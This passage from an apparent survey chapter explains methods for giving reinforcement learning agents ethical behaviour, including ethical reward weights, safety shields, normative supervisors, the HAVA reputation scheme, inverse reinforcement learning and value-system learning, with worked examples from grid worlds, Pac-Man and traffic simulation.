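A designer can also compute the weight exactly and use a neural network only to train the agent afterwards. Lisa Dargasz did this in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, a master's thesis that compares ethical environments with her own method. Her agent delivers packages on a 7-by-7 grid, where one or more bridges cross dangerous water. People walk around and sometimes fall in. The agent receives −1 for pushing somebody off a bridge and 1 for rescuing someone.

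On one map, the smallest ethical weight needed was 0.53 if every run began at the same place, and 3.56 if the policy had to be ethical from every possible state. The higher figure comes from a state in which the agent is one step from delivering its package and has to turn back to save somebody, so the reward for the rescue must outweigh the reward for the delivery. Adding one such state to the starting positions can therefore change the weight for the whole environment.

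In 1,000 test runs on this map, the trained agent delivered every package, pushed nobody and carried out all 874 necessary rescues. It waited for people to clear the bridge, and it went to the place where a person was about to fall in and stood there until the person fell. In two further experiments, small changes to a map undid such results.

| What moved | Old and new weight | Old agent on the new map | Agent trained again with the new weight |
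|---|---|---|---|
| The place where people fall in, from the shore to a bridge | 1.95 and 2.2 | 61 rescue rewards for 791 duties to rescue | 817 for 817 |
| A person blocking a bridge, from the left bridge to the right one | 1.95 and 2.49 | 477 deliveries in 1,000 runs, 195 pushes | 1,000 deliveries, no pushes |

The features, pushes and rescues, meant the same on both maps, but the weight and the policy did not carry over. Dargasz trained each agent on a single map, and she accepts that a more varied set of maps might have taught the agents to cope with such changes. That would help with the policy, but the designer would still need a weight large enough for every map in the set.

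On a map of 9 by 9 squares with three bridges and four people, Dargasz stopped the computation of the weight after two hours, before it had finished. If the agent and the four people could each stand on any square, there would be 81⁵, or about 3.5 billion, arrangements. This was one implementation, from the author of a competing method, so a better program might handle this map. But each extra person would still multiply the number of arrangements by 81.

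### Strict priority and hidden thresholds

An ethical weight that works as intended always puts ethics first, which is not always what people want. Dargasz built a circular route on which a person was stuck in the water but in no danger of drowning. The agent could go straight to the rescue or take a slightly longer route and deliver its package first. Many people would accept the detour, but the agent trained in the ethical environment went straight to the rescue, because a quicker rescue has a higher ethical return and no saving on the delivery can outweigh that.

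The same agent carefully walked around the delivery point when it started next to it. Delivery ended the run, so delivering early would have meant missing the rescue reward. This behaviour comes from how Dargasz set up the runs, not from the moral value, and the designer would have to watch the agent to notice it.

A smaller weight might produce the detour, but some compromises are not optimal under any weighted sum. Take three policies with returns of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). If the weights add up to 1, the larger one is at least 0.5, so one of the extreme policies always scores at least 5 and beats the compromise, which scores 4. Deschamps and colleagues describe methods for other ways of combining objectives, such as maximizing the smaller of two returns, but these make learning more complex because the best action may depend on the rewards the agent has already received, which the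 policy then has to track.

Dargasz also objects that an agent maximising a sum of rewards can switch from one behaviour to another at a point that has no moral significance. Suppose a person is drowning two moves away, across a bridge on which a bystander is standing. If the agent crosses immediately, it has a 50 per cent chance of knocking the bystander off. If it waits nine moves, the bridge will be clear. The agent receives 1 for the rescue and −1 for knocking the bystander off, without discounting. At a 10 per cent risk of drowning per move, crossing immediately is worth 0.9² − 0.5 = 0.310 and waiting is worth 0.9¹¹ = 0.314, so the agent waits. At 11 per cent, crossing immediately is worth 0.292 and waiting is worth 0.278, so the agent crosses immediately.

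Any method that weighs consequences has to switch from one choice to another at some threshold, and a consequentialist could defend this one if the rewards were right. But the designer chose the rewards 1 and −1 without deciding where the threshold should lie, and its position followed from those numbers and the layout of the map. A large environment may have a great many such thresholds, and nobody will have examined most of them.

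### Rules that block actions

A designer can make a forbidden act impossible instead of weighing it against the task. One way is to use a shield, a program between the agent and its environment that blocks any action that could lead to a violation. Deschamps and colleagues describe shields that use temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always, never or eventually happen.

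Looking one move ahead is often not enough to prevent an agent from breaking a rule. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour a few metres from a wall can no longer avoid hitting it. To construct a shield, a program starts with all states that violate no rule. It removes every state in which no action is certain to keep the agent within the remaining set, and repeats this until there are none left to remove. Each state that is left has at least one action that is certain to keep the agent in the set, and the shield allows only such actions. The car would therefore have to brake while it still had room to stop.

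This calculation needs a model of the environment, and every pass goes through all of the model's states and actions. But the model only has to include the parts of the environment that the rule concerns. A model for protecting the vase needs the robot's position and can leave out the condition of twenty other objects. A shield for one rule can therefore take little computation in an environment that is far too large for convex hull value iteration. A rule that protects all twenty objects may need them all in its model, unless the designer can treat each one separately.

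Shielding affects what the agent has to learn. On one of Dargasz's maps, a person stood permanently on the left bridge. An agent trained without a shield learned the short route over that bridge. When she switched the shield on, the agent kept trying to enter the bridge and delivered no packages in 1,000 runs. After training with the shield, it used the right-hand bridge and delivered all 1,000 packages without pushing anyone.

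A shield of this kind can enforce "never push anyone" but not "eventually rescue the person in the water", because an agent that keeps putting off the rescue never breaks the rule at any particular moment. The shield could check the rescue rule if it had a deadline. Dargasz instead used a shield for the prohibition and trained a separate network, with its own reward, for rescues.

### What a rule has to recognize

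The normative supervisor that Tennant and colleagues describe does a similar job by logical reasoning. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, the player's figure eats dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts, and for a short time after swallowing a special pellet it can eat the ghosts for extra points. An ethical version of the game forbids eating ghosts. To enforce this norm, the supervisor needs as input each ghost's position, whether the ghost is currently edible, and a rule that moving onto its square counts as eating it. If an edible ghost is on the square above, the supervisor removes "up" from the list of actions.

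Each of these conditions is a predicate, a statement about the state that is either true or false, so it is a hand-made feature whose value is either 1 or 0. A video game's programmer can read the ghosts' positions from memory but must still define the conditions carefully. A supervisor that checks only the ghosts' current positions will fail to detect a ghost that moves onto a square at the same time as Pac-Man.

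A rule can fail when one of its predicates has to be learned, as Dargasz's bridge experiment shows. Her shield relied on a network that estimated the risk of pushing somebody off a bridge. She trained it with a person on the left bridge and then moved the person to the right one. The network did not recognize the danger there, and the agent pushed people 438 times in 1,000 runs, even though the rule against pushing was still in force and correctly worded. After she retrained the risk network, the pushes stopped, but the agent kept heading for the right bridge and made only 586 deliveries. It succeeded in every run only after she also retrained the delivery network.

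An ethical reward also depends on predicates. The penalty in the civility game requires code that detects when rubbish hits somebody, and the designer has to choose what counts as a hit. A reward is used only during training, so its predicates can use information from the simulator that the finished agent will never have, whereas a shield needs its predicates for as long as the agent is in use.

### Norms that depend on the past

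Some norms cannot be checked from the present situation alone. Suppose the owner of the vase room adds a rule that if the robot breaks the vase, it must report this before leaving. When the robot is at the door and the vase is broken, none of the thirty states records whether the robot has reported it.

An automaton, a small machine with a few states of its own, can keep the record. Its states here are "nothing to report", "report due", and "norm violated". Breaking the vase moves it from "nothing to report" to "report due". Reporting the damage moves it back, and leaving while a report is due moves it to "norm violated". A planner then treats each combination of a room state and an automaton state as one state, so there are at most 30 × 3 = 90 states.

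Ten norms with three automaton states each have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. The vase room would grow to as many as 1.8 million states, and the grid with twenty objects to about 6 × 10¹². Many combinations may be impossible, especially if several norms react to the same event. If a shield prevents every violation, the third state of each automaton never occurs and the factor falls to 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A neural network can avoid listing the combinations by taking the ten automaton states as ten extra inputs. The exact methods cannot do this, because both convex hull value iteration and shield construction go through the states one by one.

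Temporal logic does not suit every set of norms either. *HAVA* (Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) cites work suggesting that the logic most often used for shields cannot capture certain normative systems, and gives this as a reason to allow different kinds of norms to be represented differently.

### Rules with reasons and priorities

Fixed rules also need a way to resolve conflicts between them. In Dargasz's own method, the agent uses default rules, which link a fact to a duty and can override one another. For example, if somebody is in the water, the agent has a reason to rescue them, and if somebody is on the bridge, it has a reason not to push them. The agent learns these rules, and which one takes priority, from a "moral judge" that corrects it and states the reason it should have acted on. In the experiments, the judge was a program with its own rules, so the moral content still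 came from a designer.

The reason-based agent runs on the map of 9 by 9 squares, where computing the weight for the ethical environment timed out. It made all 1,000 deliveries there and completed 568 of 577 rescues, but it pushed somebody off the bridge 40 times. When the place where people fall in moved, Dargasz had to retrain only the rescue network. On the smaller map, however, the reason-based agent rescued fewer people than the agent with the ethical weight and sometimes pushed somebody off the bridge. It had learned to put rescue first, and it hurried even when waiting one move would have avoided the push and still saved the person.

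The agent has no way of adjusting its priorities to probabilities. Dargasz repeatedly put it in a conflict where pushing past somebody had a 50 per cent chance of knocking them into the water. At a 10 per cent risk of drowning per step, the agent arrived in time in 761 and 719 of 1,000 runs in two tests. Raising the risk to 11 per cent made no notable difference, and the agent had no hidden threshold at which its priorities would change. At 30 per cent, it saved only 413 people and still knocked 450 off the bridge. A person who knew those odds might well change the priority.

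### HAVA: fixed rules with learned social norms

A driver who accelerates violently breaks a social norm but no traffic law. Varys and colleagues argue that such norms are too numerous and too changeable to write down. Their method, the Hybrid Approach to Value Alignment (HAVA), combines written rules for law and safety with social norms learned from recorded behaviour. The written rules determine which actions are permitted in each state. If the agent chooses any other action, the program carries out the closest permitted one instead. The learned norms identify the actions that people usually take. The agent may depart from these, but doing so damages its reputation.

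The reputation is a number w between 0 and 1 that multiplies the task reward. A positive reward r becomes wr, and a negative one becomes r(2 − w), so an agent with a reputation of 0 earns nothing for success and pays double for each cost. To update w, the program measures the distance d between the chosen action and the nearest action that each part allows. It computes max((τ − d)/τ, 0), where τ is the largest tolerable distance, and takes the lower of the two results as δ. The new reputation is

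min(w + α(eʷ − 1) + 0.001, δ).

A violation lowers w at once, and w recovers gradually while the agent complies. The parameter α sets how quickly w recovers. Recovery from 0 to 1 takes four steps at α = 10 and 45 steps at α = 0.1. Because the rewards now depend on past conduct, w must be added to the state, much like the state of an automaton.

Varys and colleagues first illustrate this on a grid of 49 squares, nine of which are grass. The rules forbid leaving the grid, and the social norm is to keep off the grass. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. They compare the returns of three routes.

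| α | Steps to recover | Route with the worst violation | Route with a lesser violation | Route around the lawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 86 | 76 | 67 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 75 | 67 |
| 2 | 7 | −5 | 73 | 67 |
| 1.2 | 9 | −8 | 27 | 67 |
| 1 | 10 | −8 | 6 | 67 |

At α = 10, the agent that takes the worst route reaches the goal with its full reputation restored. At α = 5, it arrives with a reputation of 0.26 and receives 26 points instead of 100. α does not affect the return of the route around the lawn, so a designer can lower α until that route has the highest return. Lowering α this way replaces the search for an ethical weight and does not require the convex hull.

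However, the result is just as specific to one environment, because it depends on whether the agent has time to recover its reputation between the violation and the reward. Walking across the grass at the start of a long journey loses the agent little reward if nothing else of value happens for a while. Even at α = 0, the constant 0.001 restores a full reputation after 1,000 good steps. Varys and colleagues therefore advise choosing α to suit the length of the run.

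The second experiment uses SUMO, a traffic simulator with continuous positions and speeds. The agent, a deep Q-network, has to cross a busy junction, choosing one of 11 speed changes about 220 times. The written rules are a limit of 50 kilometres an hour and the simulator's rules for priority and safe driving. A learned model predicts the range of speeds that drivers normally use, and the agent's reputation falls to 0 if its speed is more than 1 kilometre an hour outside this range.

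| Agent | Time steps to cross | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated drivers | 217 to 225 | Wait for the vehicle that has priority |
| HAVA, α = 0.1 | About 225 | Waits for about as long as the drivers |
| HAVA, α = 0.5 or 10 | About 200 | Crosses faster than the drivers |
| Written rules only | About 150 | Accelerates violently to avoid having to stop |
| Learned norms only | About 160 | Accelerates normally, then crosses without giving way |

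The comparison makes a good case for using both parts. The agent with rules alone drove legally but aggressively, and the agent with learned norms alone stopped giving way as soon as that earned it more reward. Varys and colleagues had switched off the simulator's safety rules for that second agent, so nothing else would have prevented this.

The claim that HAVA drives like a person is weaker. Its speeds did not differ significantly from those of the drivers (p = 0.42), but that does not prove there was no difference. The drivers were also simulated, using the same driving model that enforced HAVA's safety rules. Real drivers would have been a harder test. The simulator also supplied the predicates, because it always has data on where every vehicle is and which one has priority.

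Varys and colleagues acknowledge that HAVA cannot distinguish good manners from bad if both are legal and both occur in the data. If some recorded drivers cut in front of others without breaking a rule, the agent can do the same and keep its full reputation.

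## Values inferred from human behaviour

HAVA's learned norms record how fast drivers usually go, but not why. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reasons as a reward function. If people take two extra moves to walk round the vase, they must prefer not to break it, so the inferred reward function penalises breaking it. A robot with this reward function can plan in places where nobody has demonstrated anything, provided the features mean the same there.

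In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell characterised the set of rewards that make a given policy optimal. They then derived algorithms for rewards stored as a table and for rewards that are linear in a list of features. Later researchers mostly used the linear form and looked for ways to choose among the many rewards that fit the observed behaviour.

### Matching feature expectations

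Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a robot can perform about as well as an expert without finding the expert's reward. They were motivated by tasks such as driving, where it is hard to write down exactly how to trade one aim against another. They assumed that the expert maximises a reward that is linear in known features.

The method depends on feature expectations, which are the discounted totals of each feature that a policy can expect to accumulate:

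μ(π) = E[φ(s₁) + γφ(s₂) + γ²φ(s₃) + …].

These are the totals for three routes through the vase room at γ = 0.9.

| Route | Door | Broken vase | Carpet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight over the vase | 0.729 | 2.439 | 0 |
| Round by the carpet | 0.590 | 0 | 2.439 |
| Round by the bare floor | 0.590 | 0 | 0 |

Because the reward is linear, the expected return of a policy is θ·μ(π). With the weights (10, −2, −1), the three rows again give returns of 2.41, 3.47 and 5.90.

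The guarantee takes one line. If the robot's totals μ(π) lie within a distance ε of the expert's totals μ_E, and the length of the weight vector θ is at most 1, then

|θ·μ(π) − θ·μ_E| ≤ ‖θ‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε.

This holds for every θ of that length, including the expert's own, so nobody needs to know the expert's weights. The limit on the weights is necessary because weights ten times as large could make the loss ten times as large. The guarantee also fails if the expert cares about something outside the feature list.

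To find a matching policy, the algorithm keeps a list of the policies it has tried. In each round it chooses the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert outscores every policy on the list by the widest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the list. It stops when the margin is small. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* compares the weights to a classifier that separates the expert from all earlier policies. In this comparison, the planner looks for a policy that the classifier would mistake for the expert's.

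Suppose the owner always goes round by the bare floor, and the list starts with the straight route. The planner can break ties between equally good policies either way, and in the third round it happens to choose the carpet.

| Round | Policy added to the list | Door, vase, carpet | Weights chosen next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Straight over the vase | 0.729, 2.439, 0 | −0.06, −1.00, 0 |
| 2 | Stay on the bare floor for ever | 0, 0, 0 | 0.96, −0.29, 0 |
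| 3 | Round by the carpet | 0.590, 0, 2.439 | 0.93, −0.28, −0.23 |
| 4 | Round by the bare floor | 0.590, 0, 0 | None, since the totals match |

The first weights give the door a slightly negative value, because the owner's route reaches it later than the straight route does. The second round corrects this. The three sets of weights require three runs of value iteration, and Abbeel and Ng prove that the number of rounds stays small.

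The robot ends up behaving exactly like the owner, but with the wrong reward. Rescaled so that the door is worth 10, its final weights are about (10, −3.0, −2.4), whereas hers are (10, −2, −1). The difference has no effect in this room. But if a single square of carpet replaced the vase and the rest of the floor were bare, the owner would walk straight across, for a return of 6.39 instead of 5.90 for the detour. Under the learned weights the straight route is worth only 5.11, so the robot would take the detour. The guarantee covers behaviour only in the environment of the demonstrations, not use of the weights elsewhere.

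### People who usually choose well

Real people are less consistent than this owner. If one visitor in twenty walks into the vase, no sensible reward makes both the accident and the nineteen detours optimal. Maximum causal entropy inference, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues developed, allows for such lapses. It selects the most random policy among those whose feature expectations match the demonstrations, which keeps assumptions beyond that match to a minimum. "Causal" means that each choice may depend only on what has happened so far, not on future chance events.

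With a linear reward, the result is a person who usually picks good actions and occasionally picks worse ones. The ordinary Bellman backup takes the maximum over actions. The soft version replaces it with a smooth function:

Q(s, a) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s′) + γV(s′)],

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a),

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

The worse an action is compared with the best one, the less likely the person is to take it. When one action is far better than the rest, she almost always takes it, and V(s) is almost equal to the maximum. When two actions are equally good, she takes each half the time.

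To fit the weights, the algorithm raises the probability of the demonstrations step by step. The direction of each step has a simple form, the demonstrated feature totals minus the totals expected under the current weights:

gradient = μ_E − μ(π_θ).

In a simple example, visitors choose once, at the start, between the straight route and a detour over bare floor, and the door's weight is fixed at 10. With no penalty for the vase, the straight route is worth 7.29 and the detour 5.90, so the model predicts that 80 per cent of visitors will go straight. The expected vase total is 0.80 × 2.439 = 1.95. If only 5 per cent of visitors go straight, the demonstrated total is 0.05 × 2.439 = 0.12. The gradient is 0.12 − 1.95 = −1.83, so the vase's weight falls. It stops falling at about −1.78, where the model also predicts that 5 per cent will go straight.

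The inferred penalty depends on both how much visitors care about the vase and how careful they are. If they were twice as careless but cared just as much, the algorithm would infer a smaller penalty. If nobody ever broke the vase, the penalty would grow without limit, because every increase makes perfect behaviour a little more probable. A designer would have to stop the training or limit the size of the weights.

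The algorithm has to plan again at every gradient step. It repeats the soft backup until the values settle, then follows the resulting policy forward through the states to find its expected totals. On the grid with twenty objects, the backups alone would take well over two hours for two hundred gradient steps of a hundred sparse sweeps each, at a billion multiplications per second. Road networks are much smaller, and researchers fitted an early maximum entropy model to more than 100,000 miles of GPS traces from Pittsburgh taxi drivers, using hand-made features such as the type of road and the number of lanes. The model could recommend routes that used some of the drivers' own tricks for avoiding traffic.

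### Pac-Man and the ghosts

The best-known application to ethical behaviour uses the version of Pac-Man in which eating ghosts counts as wrong. Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, wanted an agent to learn this rule from examples while still learning to score points from the game itself. A dot is worth 10 points, a ghost 200 and a win 500. Losing subtracts 500 points, and every step subtracts 1.

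The demonstrations were a hundred games played by an agent trained with reinforcement learning, not by human players. The agent received the game's own reward, with a penalty of 1,000 points for each ghost eaten, so eating a ghost lowered its total reward by 800 points. Random moves replaced 3 per cent of its own to imitate human error.

The reward for the inverse problem had four features: the numbers of dots and ghosts eaten in the current step, whether Pac-Man has won, and whether Pac-Man has lost. Noothigattu and colleagues took these from the factors in the game's reward, leaving out only the constant penalty per step. They first tested the method on games by an agent that played only for points. The next table rescales all weights so that the weight for a dot is 10.

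| Source of the weights | Dot | Win | Ghost | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The game's reward | 10 | 500 | 200 | −500 |
| Learned from play for points | 10 | 569 | 1,158 | −3,890 |
| Reward used to train the ghost-sparing demonstrator | 10 | 500 | −800 | −500 |
| Learned from the ghost-sparing demonstrations | 10 | 194 | −3,418 | −825 |

Noothigattu and colleagues describe the weights from the first test as almost equivalent to the true ones in terms of the optimal policies, but the ghost's weight is nearly six times its true value and the loss's weight is nearly eight times. The same pattern appeared on a smaller scale in the vase room. In the fourth row, the ghost's weight has the right sign and is large enough to change the behaviour.

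An agent trained on the learned weights averaged 1,269 points over 100 games and ate 0.03 ghosts per game. Without eating ghosts, no agent can score more than 1,370. An agent trained only for points averaged 1,676 out of a maximum of 2,170.

A third component, the orchestrator, chooses which of the two policies to follow at each step. It is a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns which of a few options gives the highest reward in each situation. The feedback for each choice is a weighted average of two estimates, one using the learned reward and one using the game's reward. Each estimate adds the immediate reward to the value of the next state, because a single step towards a ghost may earn no immediate reward. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 sets the weight on the estimate that uses the learned reward.

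For moderate values of λ, the orchestrator learned to use the ghost-sparing policy while any ghost was edible and the points policy the rest of the time, when there was no rule to break. Noothigattu and colleagues chose to combine finished policies so that an observer could see at every step which policy was in control. They could instead have added the two rewards together before training or pooled the two kinds of demonstration.

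The agent's behaviour switches abruptly as the parameter λ changes, so a designer cannot use λ to adjust the agent's caution gradually. At 0.215 the agent ate many ghosts, and at 0.22 it ate almost none. As with ethical weights set by hand, the switching point depends on the numbers in the particular environment, so a designer would have to find it by trying values.

The designers had also supplied most of the rule through the features they chose. Someone who can program "ghosts eaten in this step" has already written the predicate that a normative supervisor would need, and could forbid the act directly. The demonstrations only had to determine the sign and size of four weights. The orchestrator had similar help, because its only information about the game, apart from a constant, was the distance to the nearest edible ghost, which is what matters for the rule.

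This experiment used features to compute Q as well as the reward. The maze holds 97 dots, and the combinations of eaten and uneaten dots alone number about 10²⁹, too many for a table of values. Noothigattu and colleagues instead made Q a weighted sum of features of the state and action, such as the distance to the nearest food and whether a collision with a ghost is possible. These features removed the need to enumerate states, which reward features alone cannot do. They are even more specific to Pac-Man than the reward features.

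### Rewarding agreement with human behaviour

Wu and Lin's method, ethics shaping, adds a bonus or penalty to the task reward depending on how people behave in the same state, rather than inferring a reward from scratch. It can use recordings of people going about their ordinary activities, which are much easier to collect than the recordings inverse reinforcement learning needs, of people doing the robot's task well.

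The method first estimates a human policy by counting how often people took each action in each state. From each count it subtracts the average for that state, giving a number Δ. The estimated probability that an action is the right one is then proportional to

(C / (1 − C))^Δ,

where C is the confidence placed in the data. At the value Wu and Lin used, C = 0.95, the fraction is 19.

During training, the method compares this estimate with the agent's policy. If people almost never take an action and the agent is more likely to take it than they are, the agent receives a penalty. If people nearly always take an action and the agent is less likely to, the agent receives a bonus for taking it. Otherwise it receives neither. Both amounts are proportional to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, so they shrink as the agent's policy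 approaches the human one.

The estimate gives very low probabilities to actions that a sizeable minority of people take. Suppose that of ten people on the square before the vase, six step up onto the carpet and four step down onto the bare floor. The two counts differ by two, so the formula makes the carpet 19² = 361 times as probable as the bare floor, which gets about 0.3 per cent. If the designer treats anything below 1 per cent as something people do not do, the robot is penalised for keeping off the carpet. The formula comes from work on direct human feedback and assumes that each state has only one right action, but common behaviour often includes several.

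Wu and Lin tested the method in three small worlds, each time using SARSA, a learner that updates Q-values from the actions it actually takes.

| World | Task reward | What the human data add | Result of shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grab a Milk | Reach the milk quickly | Comfort crying babies, do not step on quiet ones | Fewer quiet babies crossed, more crying babies comforted |
| Driving and Avoiding | Avoid collisions, drive straight | Avoid injured cats | Far fewer cats hit, about as many collisions |
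| Driving and Rescuing | Avoid collisions, drive straight | Pick up confused elderly people from the road | Many more people rescued, slightly lower task reward |

The milk world is a grid of 10 by 10 squares with sixteen babies, five of them crying. The robot has 48,620 equally short routes to the milk, so it has many ways to help babies without taking a longer route. It learned to comfort more babies than the people in the data did, because it could plan a route past several crying babies, while the people wandered about and helped one only when they were next to it.

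Wu and Lin also simulated the people, generating all the human data from random walks that followed ethical rules. In the milk world, the rules applied 95 per cent of the time. The drivers in the second world prioritised avoiding cats over avoiding collisions, which most people probably do not do. The experiments show that the agent can learn a rule from data that contain it, but they do not test the method's assumption that the ordinary behaviour of real people is mostly ethical.

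Ethics shaping needs little computation, since counting replaces all the repeated planning and the agent trains only once. However, it needs more data. In a state that nobody has visited, every action gets the same probability and the agent receives no guidance, so people have to supply examples for each state separately. Wu and Lin acknowledge that inverse reinforcement learning generalises to unseen states, which a separate count for each state cannot do.

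Wu and Lin also claim an advantage with norms that involve time. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz had argued that inverse reinforcement learning cannot infer a norm that depends on past events unless the state records those events. Wu and Lin propose keeping only recent data for each state, so that bonuses and penalties fade once a norm goes out of use. This helps when a society changes its norms, but not with a rule such as reporting the broken vase before leaving, because the state still does not record past events.

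### A robot that is unsure what its owner wants

All these methods produce a single reward or policy, which the robot then treats as settled. In 2016, David Abel, James MacGlashan and Michael Littman proposed that the robot should stay uncertain about what is right. According to Wu and Lin, they treat the ethical utility function as a hidden part of the state in a partially observable Markov decision process, a model in which the agent has only partial information about its situation. The robot assigns a probability to each possible utility function and may act to learn more, as it would with any other hidden part of the state.

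The vase room illustrates when asking the owner is worthwhile. Suppose the robot assigns probability p to the owner minding a broken vase, with a penalty of 2 per state, and 1 − p to her not minding at all. Asking her takes one move, and she answers truthfully. These are the expected returns.

| Plan | If she minds | If she does not | Expected return at p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight | 2.41 | 7.29 | 5.34 |
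| Go round | 5.90 | 5.90 | 5.90 |
| Ask, then choose the better route | 5.31 | 6.56 | 6.06 |

Asking is best when p is between about 20 and 53 per cent. Below that range, the robot is confident enough to drive over the vase, and above it, the detour loses less reward than asking. Nobody has to program a rule for when to ask, because it follows from the possible rewards and their probabilities. But the designer still has to list the possible rewards, and the robot will never ask about anything missing from the list.

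Wu and Lin note that earlier test problems of this kind, including one called Burning Room, had very few states. Researchers kept them small because, when planning over beliefs, the best action depends on both the belief and the state, so a planner has to consider pairs of belief and state. If it rounds probabilities to steps of 10 per cent, two possible rewards give 11 beliefs, or 330 pairs for the thirty states of the vase room. Ten possible rewards give 92,378 beliefs and about 2.8 million pairs. Even three levels of importance for each of the 22 features in the larger grid would make 3²², or about 31 billion, possible rewards before counting any beliefs.

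A truthful answer at least settles the question at once. If the owner's answers are right only 90 per cent of the time, a "yes" raises p from 40 to 86 per cent, and a second "yes" raises it to 98. The planner must therefore account for every possible sequence of answers.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in 2016. It models the human and the robot as players in a game who receive the same reward, but only the human knows what that reward is. She also knows that the robot is watching, whereas ordinary inverse reinforcement learning treats the demonstrator as if she were alone. She can therefore teach it deliberately, and may walk in an exaggerated circle round the vase to show that it should be avoided. This takes her a few extra moves, but the robot then avoids the vase on every later trip.

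This kind of teaching makes planning even harder, because the meaning of the human's action depends on what she would have done under a different reward. A planner can treat the human and robot as one team that does not know the reward. It must then choose an action for the robot and a rule that gives the human an action for each possible reward. With four actions each and ten possible rewards, there are 4¹⁰ × 4, or about 4.2 million, combinations to compare for every pair of state and belief.

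In 2018, Dhruv Malik and colleagues avoided most of these comparisons by using the fact that the human knows the reward. If the robot's plan for responding to each human action is fixed, the human can find her best action for any one reward without considering what she would do under the other nine. That takes 4 × 10 = 40 comparisons for each plan, and the planner has to search only over the robot's four actions. The number of combinations no longer grows exponentially with the number of possible rewards. The new update gives the same best plan as the old one, and it also works with people who choose imperfectly, as long as their choices follow a known rule. The planner can therefore solve larger problems, but it must still work through states and beliefs, so large state spaces remain unmanageable.

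In *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection. A robot that learns in such a game may behave well, but it learns values only implicitly, and nobody can extract the meaning of a particular value from it.

### Learning what a value means and how much it matters

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* separates these two questions. It first learns one reward for each named value, which measures how far an action promotes that value. It then learns how much weight a particular person gives to each value. In one example, a driver weights efficiency twice as heavily as sustainability. A trip through the city centre scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, and a motorway trip scores −2.1 and −1.2.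 The weighted totals are −5.6 and −5.4, so the driver takes the motorway, which is slower but greener, even though efficiency matters more to her.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that such weights depend on the units. If fuel were measured in units ten times as large, the sustainability scores would shrink to −0.20 and −0.12, and the same weights would favour the city centre.

The first step uses comparisons between pairs of trajectories (sequences of states and actions), because demonstrations do not rank the options that a person passes over. The expert also has to indicate how much better one trajectory is. If two trips score −1.8 and −2.1, for example, the expert has to answer 0.57, where 0.5 means equally good. People could hardly give such figures reliably, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest approximating them from ratings. The second step is maximum entropy inverse reinforcement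 learning, which reruns soft value iteration over the whole state space at every training step.

The method was tested in two simulated worlds. One is a burning high-rise with 1,200 states, where a firefighter balances professionalism against proximity, meaning the effort to save lives above all else. The other is part of Shanghai's road network, with 714 road segments as its states and sustainability, comfort and efficiency as its values. In both, the learned rewards for the separate values ranked more than 98 per cent of random pairs of trajectories correctly under every mixture of weights tried, and in Shanghai they ranked every pair correctly.

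The perfect score is easy to explain because the true reward for each value in the road network is a single feature: fuel use, a comfort cost, or travel time. The neural network that learns the reward takes only these three numbers as inputs and computes their weighted average, so training only has to identify the right input for each value. In principle, comparisons among four well-chosen trajectories would be enough, and training used 7,000 comparisons. The firefighter task is a harder test because its true rewards come from rules that combine several features, which a larger neural network had to approximate.

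The second step recovered the weights for the firefighters to within about 0.002. For the drivers, it reproduced every route but did not recover every weight.

| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Learned weights | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.15, 0.41, 0.45 | 95.0% |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.13, 0.70, 0.18 | 98.3% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.54, 0.32, 0.14 | 97.8% |
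| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.34, 0.35, 0.31 | 98.3% |

The driver in the first row does not care about fuel, yet the method infers that she has some concern for it. Roads that save time in this network also tend to save fuel, so her routes fit either motive. More recordings would not help, because the experiment already used the drivers' exact policies rather than a sample of trips. On a map where the fast roads burned more fuel, the learned weights could send her along slower roads than she would choose. This fault is more serious for a method meant to state a person's values explicitly than it was for Abbeel and Ng, who only promised matching performance.

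People in a group may weigh the same values differently. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) sorts simulated people into clusters, each with its own weights, while learning one shared meaning for each value. It replaces soft value iteration with envelope Q-learning, which uses a single network for all clusters.

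Their experiments also show that a good score on comparisons can guarantee little. They compared methods in a firefighter world with 400 states, using the share of each person's preferences predicted correctly and hypervolume, which measures how well a set of policies does on both values together.

| Method | Preferences predicted | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| True rewards, for reference | | 40.5 |
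| Fixed set of comparisons | 91.5% | 0.0 |
| Earlier method with new comparisons during training | 92.2% | 35.4 |
| Clusters with new comparisons during training | 96.8% | 39.0 |

The reward learned from the fixed set of comparisons predicted over 90% of preferences, but the policies trained on it were useless. An agent maximising a learned reward seeks out high-reward states, including those where the reward is high by mistake, and the fixed set may contain few examples of those. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore ask people to compare trajectories from the agent's latest policies during training. This works far better, but people have to remain available throughout, and the researchers include reducing the number of questions in their future work.

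The results were weaker in the second world, where a car has to balance reaching its destination against safety and comfort. The method predicted 91 per cent of preferences, but its learned meaning of comfort agreed with the simulated people's in only 75 per cent of comparisons. It used four to six clusters to describe 14 different sets of weights.

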